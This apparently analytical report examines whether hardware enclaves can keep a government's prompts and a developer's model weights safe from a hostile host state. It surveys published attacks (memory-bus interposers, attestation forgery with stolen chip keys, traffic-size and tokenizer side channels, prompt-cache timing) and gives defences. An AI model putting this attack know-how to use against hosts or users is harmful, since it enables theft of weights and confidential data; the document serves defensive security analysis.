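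Intel scored the flaw at 7.9. It fixed the module between September and December 2025 by adding a state that blocks the setup command once an import has begun. Both companies published on 10 February 2026. Intel started its recovery process only then, which lets customers tell from attestation whether a server has the update. A government that relied on Intel's own verdict therefore had no warning about the old module for months after the fix existed.

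U could have avoided this problem by refusing migration. The report states whether a machine is migratable, and Swidowski and colleagues advise that, until the fix is fully deployed, customers check that it isn't. A government that reserves whole servers has little need for migration, and H can restart the model elsewhere when a server needs repair.

### Patterns, pointers and workstation GPUs

Some attacks work without decrypting the memory. AMD's memory encryption always turns the same contents at the same address into the same scrambled value. Suppose a program keeps writing either 0 or 1 to one address, and H sees the scrambled values A, B, B, A. H doesn't know which is 0, but it knows when the value changed and when it changed back. With enough observations, it can reconstruct what the program was doing. HyperTheft used these patterns in 2024 to recover the weights of neural networks,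 and a related attack called CipherSteal recovered users' inputs. Heracles, from the ETH Zurich group, later used a command for moving pages in memory to bypass the part of the encryption that depends on the address.

AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data. Asad and colleagues say that it closes this channel on current chips, but the danger remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off. They also say that leaks of this kind fall outside AMD's threat model, so they contradict AMD's security promises less than Fabricked did. U should still insist on the feature. D faces less risk when the model runs on GPUs, because the hypervisor would be observing the processor's memory and the weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time.

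StackWarp, published in 2026, corrupts the stack pointer, a register that holds the location of a program's current work. Shen and Qin report that the attack hijacks programs or damages data inside the virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.2, and lists updates for it.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on graphics processors (GPUs) that uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. An ordinary program flipped bits in the tables that control access to the GPU's memory, which gave it access to all of that memory. The researchers read another program's language-model weights and secret keys, then took over the whole computer.

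They demonstrated this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction turned off. Error correction repairs many flipped bits but slows the card by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default. The card is older than NVIDIA's confidential mode, so GPUBreach did not break that mode. Large data-centre GPUs use a different kind of memory, for which Lin and colleagues knew of no working Rowhammer attack. The attacker must also run a program on the victim's GPU, and in confidential mode the GPU is assigned only to U's virtual machine. The result would matter more if two governments shared one GPU, or if D's secret code ran next to the program that is supposed to contain it. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected by Rowhammer in some form.

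### The case for the vendors

Valamehr (2026), writing for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, says that "no product can be absolutely secure" and that more outside scrutiny makes a product stronger. Google's reviews give this some support. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud found ten vulnerabilities in TDX before Intel released it. Google's 2025 review found five more, along with 35 lesser weaknesses and suggestions, and Intel patched all five before anyone published them. Google reports no sign that anybody used them against its customers. AMD (2026) lists more flaws, several of them minor, in a February bulletin similar to those that browser and operating system makers publish every month.

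Defenders can also point out that the host of an ordinary server can read its customers' memory without exploiting any flaw. With an enclave, H needs an attack that works against the current version, and each patch blocks one. This is a large improvement for a company that mainly fears a dishonest employee.

The comparison with browsers does not hold for U, however, because a browser's user installs the patch that protects them, while U must rely on H to install the patch that protects U from H. Google found no exploitation on its own machines, but that finding does not extend to a hostile host's machines, where U would have to take H's word. Reviews also miss flaws. Intel describes a four-month study of TDX 1.5 by Microsoft's researchers, who examined 29 lines of attack, emphasizing live migration and two other new features. The study apparently missed the migration flaw that Google found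 later.

Intel's shorter list of public breaks shouldn't reassure U much either. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's processors for a flaw like Fabricked but gave up because the code that checks the boot configuration is secret and undocumented. They could study AMD's processors because AMD has published part of its firmware. A state with good engineers, or with a source inside Intel, may know more than the academics.

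### Making H prove that it has patched

Google Cloud told its customers that "no customer action is needed" for Fabricked. Tom's Hardware advised organisations to ask their provider, which for U would be H, whether it had installed the new firmware.

U should read the version from the attestation report instead. AMD's bulletin sets the minimum SEV-SNP version at 5 for Zen 5 servers (the 9005 series) and 28 for Zen 4 servers. Fabricked can forge the measurement on an unpatched server, but the server still has to sign with the key for its old version, so U's computers and D's key service will reject it once both have raised the minimum.

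Waiting for the public bulletin leaves U exposed for a long time. If U had required every new firmware version within 30 days of its release, its exposure to Fabricked on the Zen 5 servers would have ended on 26 December 2025, 145 days after the researchers' report, instead of in April, 254 days after it. AMD sends new firmware to motherboard makers first, so even an honest H might need more than 30 days. H would also have to restart every server to install the Fabricked fix, because it comes only as boot firmware. U could put the deadline in the contract and pay for enough spare machines to let H update the servers in turns.

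No deadline protects U in the days before a fix exists, but U can at least keep every attestation report it accepts, with the date and a list of what it sent. When the next bulletin appears, U's staff can look up which conversations ran on vulnerable versions and assume that H has read them. If one of them included the trade ministry's draft, the negotiators can change their position before the talks.

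## Breaks that need physical access to the machine

A list of minimum firmware versions protects U only against flaws that a vendor can fix. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit the way Intel and AMD servers encrypt their memory. The encryption circuits are part of the silicon, so the vendors cannot replace them with an update. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can record or interfere with the traffic. The attacker needs physical access to install the interposer and control of the host's software, and H has both from the day its servers arrive.

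These interposers cannot reach the memory of the largest data-centre GPUs because it is inside the GPU package. But U's draft and K, the key to D's weights, both pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU.

### What the vendors gave up for larger memories

When an enclave writes to memory, the processor scrambles each block of data using the enclave's key and the block's address:

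scrambled block = E(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address produces the repeated patterns that HyperTheft exploited. This is called deterministic encryption. Someone who watches long enough and knows roughly what the program is doing can work out which scrambled block stands for which value. *TEE Anchor* identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of the interposer attacks of 2025. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading the scrambled blocks, but it doesn't stop a circuit board attached to the wires from reading them.

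The formula also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there, so an old block still decrypts. Suppose D learns of a flaw and stops renewing its permission, so the serving software overwrites K with zeros. If H can keep that write from reaching the memory, the encrypted K stays there, and the software continues as though it had erased K.

Engineers know how to solve both problems. The processor can keep a counter for each block, raise it with every write and include it in the encryption:

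scrambled block = E(key, address, counter, data)

Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers did vary the encryption on every write, and *TEE Anchor* notes that they resisted this kind of attack. But the counters take up space. If a block holds 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory needs

2⁴⁰ ÷ 2⁶ = 2³⁴ ≈ 17 billion counters.

At eight bytes each, the counters would fill an eighth of the memory, which is far too much to keep inside the processor. If they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore old counters along with old data. The processor therefore has to protect them with a tree of hashes, much like the one in a transparency log, and check part of the tree whenever it fetches a block.

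According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, Intel gave up a stronger memory encryption scheme to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. An enclave of 512 megabytes could not hold even a small language model, so the compromise that makes these attacks possible also helps make confidential AI practical.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers had attacked enclaves through the memory wiring before. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses an enclave used, which the processor does not encrypt, and learned from the pattern what the program was doing (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, so defenders of enclaves could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would attempt such an attack.

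WireTap, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed on 30 September 2025, cost under $1,000. It worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. The team used the interposer only to read memory traffic. By matching scrambled blocks against a dictionary, they recovered an SGX attestation key, the secret that lets others trust a chip's reports, in under 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

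The team tested its forged reports on blockchain networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the team joined the test version of Secret Network, which keeps its users' data in enclaves. The network accepted the forged report and sent the team a seed that only its genuine enclaves should have.

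Battering RAM, published at about the same time by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic instead of just recording it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts up and checks its memory. Later it makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can restore old encrypted blocks or move blocks from one region to another. Keysight (2025) reports that this gave the researchers full read and write access to SGX enclave memory and let them falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to KU Leuven, the parts cost less than 50 euros. Battering RAM also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same Leuven team.

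Neither attack worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. In early October 2025, U could still have protected itself by refusing older machines.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

That defence lasted four weeks, until five of the seven WireTap researchers and one new colleague published TEE.fail on 28 October. The attack works on DDR5 and also costs under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the platforms concerned as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6.

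The attack recovers a secret key while the enclave is using it to sign something. Signing software works through the key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects one entry from a table of precomputed numbers. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit key requires 64 selections. Deterministic encryption gives each entry a recognisable scrambled form, so an attacker who has catalogued the 16 forms can read off the selections and reconstruct the key, even if the software is carefully written so that its running time does not depend on the key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to recover the key.

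A single interposer can monitor only a small part of a server's memory. This does not protect U, because the host's software decides where in memory each page goes, and H can put the pages it wants to watch in the monitored part.

Each Intel processor has a key that Intel certifies, and the researchers extracted this key. An enclave written by Intel holds it and uses it to approve a second key, which signs the reports. Someone who has the first key can create a second key, approve it and sign any report for either SGX or TDX. The researchers took their key from a machine that Intel's verification software rated "UpToDate", its highest rating. According to the Ritual essay, one of the researchers' forged reports got the same rating even though it contained nonsensical measurements, and the attack takes about 15 minutes.

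The attack also undermines GPU attestation, even though it never touches a GPU. Only NVIDIA's driver inside the enclave ties a GPU's report to the GPU in use, and if H can forge the processor's report, H doesn't need to run that driver. H can get a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another server and present it alongside the forged processor report. Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any enclave.

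On AMD's processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that a program inside the confidential virtual machine was using, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, but a server typically uses such a signing key to prove its identity when it opens an encrypted connection. The relay attack on Cocos AI's connections depended on stealing the enclave's private key. H could do this with $1,000 of equipment, though it seemed difficult when the flaw came to light.

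### The ministry's checks on an unprotected machine

Suppose H's intelligence service buys one server with a current Intel processor, installs every update and extracts the chip's key in its own laboratory. It saves the key in a file on an ordinary GPU server that has no enclave. A short program on that server answers U's requests for attestation.

Like OPAQUE's broker, D's key service cannot distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from a genuine one, so it sends K, and H decrypts the weights. The trade ministry then connects and carries out its usual checks.

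| What U checks | What H supplies |
|---|---|
| The report contains U's challenge | The program copies the challenge into the forged report |
| The certificates lead to Intel's root | Intel's real certificate for the extracted key, which H uses to approve a signing key of its own |
| The firmware is new enough | The chip was fully updated when H took its key |
| The measurement matches | The measurement of version 12, which U's auditors approved |
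| The GPU's report is valid | A genuine report from a GPU in another server |
| The free field contains the right hash | A hash of H's own public key |

All six checks pass. The ministry sends its draft, and the model gives the same answer it would have given in an enclave, because it is the same model. H reads the draft and the answer as plain text. U's record of accepted reports would normally help it trace a conversation to a flawed firmware version, but here every report appears to come from a machine without flaws.

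Updates do not solve this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors through microcode. A future update might force H to extract a new key, but that would take another quarter of an hour.

### DDRop

TEE.fail only eavesdropped on memory traffic, and its equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an alert inspector might have noticed. DDRop, which researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published in September 2026, runs at the memory's normal speed. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that someone can install its board in minutes, and that the parts cost $159 per system when building ten, excluding research and assembly. After that one visit, H can carry out the attack entirely in software.

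The interposer makes the memory module discard chosen writes. The processor receives no error, and when it next reads an affected address, it gets the old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first attack of its kind on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity, not just the secrecy, of an up-to-date TDX system.

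Intel's TDX module fills every new address table with empty entries before use. H discards that write, so the table keeps data that H prepared earlier. One of H's virtual machines can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

They used it in two ways. To read U's enclave while it was running, H would attack its debug setting, as in Fabricked, the software attack on AMD's processors. H can again only scramble the setting, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

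1 − (½)ⁿ

which gives 75% after two attempts and 97% after five. H can then have the processor decrypt the enclave's memory, copy the draft and put the original settings back. The enclave continues running, and its attestation status is unchanged.

The other use is forgery, which has the same result as in Fabricked, except that no patch will follow. H starts the doctored version 12b in a virtual machine of its own and gives it the measurement of version 12. Intel's module then signs the false report.

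How much of this works depends on which of Intel's two integrity modes the server uses. Logical integrity, the default, marks enclave memory to keep ordinary software out. With cryptographic integrity, the processor also uses the enclave's key to compute a check code, which it stores with each block of memory. H cannot produce a valid code for another enclave's memory, so it can no longer corrupt U's settings and switch on debugging. Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores, and had already recommended it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

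| | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| H switches on debugging in U's running enclave | Yes, 50% per attempt | No |
| H forges the measurement of its own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The stronger mode does not prevent the forgery, because H's virtual machine has its own key and the processor computes valid codes for it. This makes the mode much less useful to U. It protects a conversation with an honest enclave, but H decides which machine answers the next connection and can direct it to version 12b. D has the same problem, because its key service would send K to the doctored version.

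SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited than on Intel's processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues say they can interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, but claim to forge attestation only on Intel's TDX. On this evidence, a government choosing hardware today might prefer AMD. However, Battering RAM falsified AMD's attestation on DDR4, and Fabricked did so on Zen 5 with software alone until AMD fixed the flaw.

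### How far one key reaches

Most verifiers check only that a genuine, updated chip signed the attestation report, not which chip signed it. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one Intel server can therefore sign passing reports for any number of unprotected machines, running any software, in any country.

A third state could also steal the model. It could buy a second-hand server, extract its key and ask D's key service for K, without going near H's data centre. It would still need the encrypted weights, but many people handle that file because D treats it as safe to copy. Encrypting the weights with a different key for each server would not help much, since every copy contains the same model and the thief needs only one. U's losses are easier to contain because each conversation has its own session key, so an attacker gets only the conversations it manages to redirect or record.

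All of Secret Network's validators, the computers that process its transactions, hold the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key from its enclave, without forging any attestation, and used it to obtain the master key. Because the validators share that key, this exposed the whole network's confidential data.

The Ritual essay draws a useful distinction from cases like this. If five hosts run the same calculation, one honest host is enough to reveal that another has tampered with the answer, so adding hosts makes tampering harder to hide. With secrets, each additional host is another place where the secret can leak. If each of five hosts had an independent 10% chance of breaking its enclave, the chance of D losing its weights would be

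1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A consortium that spreads a model over several countries to keep any one of them from controlling it would be taking this risk.

A list of approved machines reduces the damage. Each Intel report can be traced to a particular platform, so D and U could accept only the 105 servers they expect to use and reject all other chips, even genuine ones. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, restricted to processors in physically secure places. According to the Ritual essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them.

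| Where the attacker got the key | Reports accepted without a list | Reports accepted with a list |
|---|---|---|
| A second-hand server | Yes | No |
| A server in an unrelated data centre | Yes | No |
| One of the listed servers in H's building | Yes | Yes, until U and D remove that server |

The list protects against everyone except whoever controls a listed machine. H controls listed machines, and it can open one of the 105 servers at night. With DDRop, H does not have to steal a key, because the listed chip itself signs the false measurement, so withdrawing stolen keys would not help.

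Compiling the list is also difficult. The Ritual essay notes that a TDX report from Google's cloud contains nothing to show that the machine is Google's. Its author could start Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks the same. Intel has designed a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular platform. Resetting the platform gives it a new identity, so reports signed under the old one no longer match the current endorsement. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Even with such tools, H would sign the endorsement, so a list is worth having for U only if U's own inspectors compile it and something prevents H from opening the servers after the inspectors leave.

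### Whose problem is it?

Intel responded that WireTap and Battering RAM both fall outside what it promises. It says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or anti-replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It cited a 2021 paper in which it had said so, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop. NVIDIA also says its confidential computing does not cover physical attacks. So all the companies whose chips protect U's draft from H exclude the attacks that H is best placed to carry out.

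The vendors have a reasonable case, because they published the limitation years before anyone exploited it and they sell mainly to large cloud companies with well-guarded buildings. The Ritual essay, which is otherwise critical, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards and fit it to a live server, and anyone who notices could talk.

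Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion of physical attacks, arguing that they are exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. This goes a little too far, because an enclave that stops only remote intruders and dishonest administrators is still useful. But it is a fair criticism of products whose buyers are told they no longer need to trust the operator, since they must still trust the operator to guard the machine.

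De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs. Technicians, administrators and contractors already work at the racks. Someone could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module while a server is in transit or being set up. A government can also compel a company to give it access.

Each of these applies more strongly between states. H's technicians would be acting on orders, so the people who might reveal an attack would be government employees with security clearances. A third state could carry out a supply-chain attack without H's knowledge. In the arrangement where the machines are in U's territory, D would have to worry about U and about every warehouse and customs shed the machines pass through on the way.

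When a private company in a neutral country acts as host, the main danger is compelled access, which even an honest company may be unable to refuse. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Few governments would use armed force to read a trade ministry's draft, but most could get a court order for access.

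The Ritual essay quotes a different defence from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it is a mistake to promise that customers can stop trusting the host. In her view, the technology exists to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", and a cloud company would not risk its business by stealing from customers when one whistleblower could ruin it. DDRop weakens the argument about expense because it costs only $159. The argument about business risk still holds for a company that depends on its reputation with thousands of customers, but it is much weaker for a state that hosts a model for a few others and can punish whistleblowers.

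### RAND's condition

The RAND report sorts the protection of a model's weights into five levels. According to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the top two levels, 4 and 5, are meant to protect against highly sophisticated attackers, including states. RAND recommends enclaves as part of that protection, but only if they resist physical attack.

By Intel and AMD's own account, their enclaves in current servers do not meet this condition. A developer that puts its most dangerous model in one of these enclaves, in someone else's building, has not followed RAND's advice, even if every attestation report is valid.

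Part of RAND's reasoning is also out of date. Its 2024 report describes how attackers get into protected hardware by drilling, probing or freezing it, or by dissolving it in acid, and judges that probably only large organisations that do this at scale acquire the skill. That may still be true of the devices the report was discussing, such as smartcards and the tamper-resistant modules that banks use for keys, but it was too optimistic for enclaves in ordinary servers. Chuang and colleagues describe their attack as within the reach of computer hobbyists, and the DDRop team says it has released its designs and code.

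A later RAND guide to AI security, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less careful. It lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX and SGX among the available products. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a firm that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel says the opposite about its own server memory encryption. A ministry that relied on the guide could buy these products believing they satisfy the earlier report.

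Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a detailed standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (first version, May 2026). It defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators, that is working towards the same level. Its goal includes physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as computer security. An enclave that a hobbyist can break into for $1,000 therefore contributes little to level 5 unless other safeguards keep both hobbyists and the host away from the server.

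RAND and its successors wrote for the owners of model weights, and nobody has written a comparable standard for protecting a government's questions. U would benefit from adopting the same condition, because K and the ministry's draft pass through the same memory. U has one advantage over D because it can choose what to send message by message. It can send H's machines a request to summarise a published tariff schedule with little risk, but it should hold back the draft negotiating position until it knows who can open the server.

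## What leaves the enclave in normal use

Even if nobody opens the server, the firmware has no known flaws and the enclave runs the version that U's auditors approved, H can still watch encrypted messages arrive and leave, observe how the virtual machine uses the server's memory, and keep account records. D is exposed too, because every answer it sells transfers a little of the model's ability outside the enclave.

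### The rhythm of an encrypted answer

A chatbot usually sends its answer in pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the letters in each piece but not their number:

length of encrypted piece = length of text + a constant

If the constant is 30 bytes and H sees pieces of 34, 32 and 39 bytes, H knows that the answer begins with pieces of 4, 2 and 9 characters. The gaps between pieces vary too.

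In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a question. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions and tested them on 20 unseen wordings.

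The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, where a perfect classifier would score 100%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores of 71 to 84%.

An eavesdropper on public traffic has a harder task, because very few people ask about any one topic. For a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. This projection seems to rest on a small test. For several models, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 test questions would explain the drop:

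10,000 ÷ 2,340 ≈ 4.27 false alarms for every 0.5 conversations caught

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

The "100%" probably means no false alarms among a few thousand questions, which is too few to rule out several among 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the result conservatively. But H has an easier task than the eavesdropper they studied, because all the traffic on U's reserved servers comes from U's government, and in the week before the talks a good part of it may concern the talks.

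They also tried three countermeasures. Adding random padding to each piece lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time from 98.2% to 94.8%, and mixing in fake packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, on which the countermeasures worked unusually badly. Sending tokens in groups removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

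*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results, finding a full defence in only one of seven common ways of deploying a chatbot. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and stores his conversations and the traffic they produced. He then finds the stored examples whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths, revising the guess several times. On medical and legal chats, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. A negotiating draft would be harder to reconstruct because it is less repetitive than medical questionnaires and contract clauses. However, H could easily collect examples by buying an account with the same service.

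Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) confirmed the leak in a larger study from September 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten small open models, 100 times each. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of prompt, such as mathematics or summarising, with 76.7%. Guessing among the six categories would give 16.7%. The study does not settle how much a government should worry, because each category had only ten prompts, the attacker chose from a known list of categories, and telling a trade question from a defence question may well be harder.

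U can easily close most of this leak because it doesn't need to watch answers appear word by word. The ministry can wait for the whole answer and receive it padded to a standard size. U's civil service needs 600,000 tokens per second at its busiest hour, which is 2.7 megabytes per second at about 4.5 characters per token. Padding everything to ten times its length would take 27 megabytes per second, which one ordinary fibre connection can carry.

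H could still tell from the number of questions that a ministry was busy the night before the talks. U can send all its ministries' questions through one gateway and fill quiet periods with dummy questions, so that H sees a steady flow. Dummy questions use GPU time, but U has already reserved its 105 servers, so outside the busiest hour the main extra cost is electricity.

### What the host can observe inside the server

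Padding network traffic does not help against a host that watches the server's memory. Before the model processes a question, the tokenizer, a program that runs on the main processor rather than the GPU, cuts the text into tokens by looking up letters and pairs of letters in tables. Memory encryption hides the tables' contents, but H can find out which parts of them the tokenizer reads.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this to read prompts out of Intel TDX enclaves. Intel lets the hypervisor block ranges of the enclave's memory because ordinary memory management requires it. When the enclave touches a blocked page, it stops and H learns which page it was. H then unblocks only that page and lets the enclave continue until it touches another blocked one. H narrows the location from a page to 64 bytes by measuring whether the processor has recently fetched a particular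 piece of memory.

Suppose the draft contains the word "tariff". The tokenizer looks up the single letters, then the neighbouring pairs "t + a", "a + r" and so on, and joins the pair with the highest priority. If it next looks up "ta + r", H knows that it joined "t" and "a". By following the lookups, H can repeat the procedure and rebuild the text. H first has to learn which address holds which table entry, which it can do by sending its own questions. The entries stay at those addresses until the software restarts.

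Hornetz and colleagues rebuilt prompts from a single recording, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Their enclaves each had one virtual processor and ran at a fixed clock speed, so a busy server would give a noisier signal, but H configures the server and decides when the enclave runs.

The attack doesn't violate Intel's security guarantees, because Intel's threat model makes software developers responsible for preventing this kind of leak. The enclave still passes every attestation check, and none of the minimum firmware versions on U's list will stop the attack. The defence has to be in the serving software.

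One defence, called oblivious RAM, shuffles the tables so that the addresses reveal nothing. Hornetz and colleagues considered the slowdown of their own version acceptable, but *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts that slowdown at 53 to 369 times and calls it impractical. The paper also found that even a well-tuned standard version made users wait about three times as long for the first token. Its alternative relies on the tables never changing, which lets the software keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles another. In a TDX enclave with an H100, this method added no measurable delay for prompts of realistic length on most of the models tested. H could still see the prompt's length.

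U could also run the tokenizer on its own computers and send the enclave a list of token numbers. Copying such a list touches memory in the same order whatever the numbers are. D would have to share its vocabulary, which is much less sensitive than its weights.

Other parts of the serving software can leak in similar ways. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes how a host can extract tokens by also watching when the enclave claims new memory and which parts of the disk it reads. The attack works on software that fetches only the weights each token needs, because the pattern of fetching then depends on the token. U should therefore prefer software that keeps the whole model in GPU memory. A survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), calls the study of such leaks in enclaves an open problem.

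### A cache shared with other customers

Sharing servers with other customers opens another leak, through response times. Serving software stores its intermediate results and saves time by reusing them when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. Addagada (2026) measured the effect in *Governing the KV Cache*, using one GPU and a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive without the stored results and 32.8 milliseconds with them.

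A customer who gets a fast answer learns that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If several states share the servers, any of them could test guesses about the others' prompts, and so could H with an ordinary account. The enclave doesn't prevent this, because the spy only sends normal prompts and times the answers.

Guessing free text this way is hopeless on current software, which compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, one block has

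152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³ possibilities.

But civil servants often write prompts from templates. Suppose the trade ministry's standard prompt is "Draft a reply to [country] on tariff heading [number]", and H knows the wording. With 200 countries and 5,000 headings, there are a million combinations, and H can test any one of them with a single request. Addagada points out that larger blocks do not help against this.

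*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that an audit in autumn 2024 detected stored prompts at 8 of 17 providers. A simple remedy is to mix a secret value for each customer into the label under which the software stores results, so identical prompts from different customers never match. vLLM, a widely used serving program, already has a setting for this. Addagada estimates that customers could still share results for a common, harmless prompt opening and keep about 93% of the time that caching saves, though he tested the defence only in simulation. U's reserved servers keep other states out of its cache, but a ministry with especially secret work may also want its own secret value.

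### Account records

H or D will normally record who sent each request, when, and how many tokens it used, even if neither can read the text. Many services also record which model answered. Some have a router, a program that reads each question and sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Anyone who can see which model answered can then infer roughly how hard the question was.

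Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways and cloud platforms and found that at least six can keep such records, linked to the caller, without storing any text. Two do so by default. Chen then ran routers on 1.7 million real requests. One router, RouteLLM, sent medical questions to the stronger model 31 percentage points less often than other questions of the same length.

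An observer can learn more from a longer log. Given 20 RouteLLM decisions from each of two people, one who often asks medical questions and one who never does, an observer could tell which was which about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This was below the 75% target Chen had set in advance, and the labels for medical questions were unreliable. When the router sorted questions by subject, the figure rose to 92%, which Chen treats as an upper estimate.

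U can avoid most of this if it chooses the model, or if the router runs inside the enclave and keeps no log. U should also pay a fixed price for its reserved servers, so that H does not need to count each ministry's tokens for billing.

### When an agent asks somebody else

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search or a database, to carry out a task in several steps. If the trade ministry asks an agent to check its draft, the agent might look up steel imports on the website of H's customs office. The enclave can encrypt the request, but the customs office can still read it. H's network staff also see which address the enclave contacted, even when the service at that address doesn't belong to H.

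The pattern of an agent's encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of task it is doing. Pouryousef's team had groups of two to five agents carry out ten kinds of task, including bargaining, contract analysis and fixing software. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect it from one agent's traffic. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so the patterns were probably clearer than they would be in a busy data centre.

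Chen mentions research on hiding an agent's intentions among decoy calls. For most tasks, U can more simply run the tools on its own computers. When the model in the enclave outputs a search request, U's computers search a copy of the database and return the result in a padded message. H then sees no outside address. This is also safer because the enclave's software can still block all other connections.

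### What the developer loses through the answers

U can copy much of what D's model can do even if the weights stay in the enclave. In distillation, U would send the model many questions, store the answers and train a smaller model to reproduce them. If the answers include the model's reasoning, the smaller model can learn the method too. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less than developing a comparable model from scratch.

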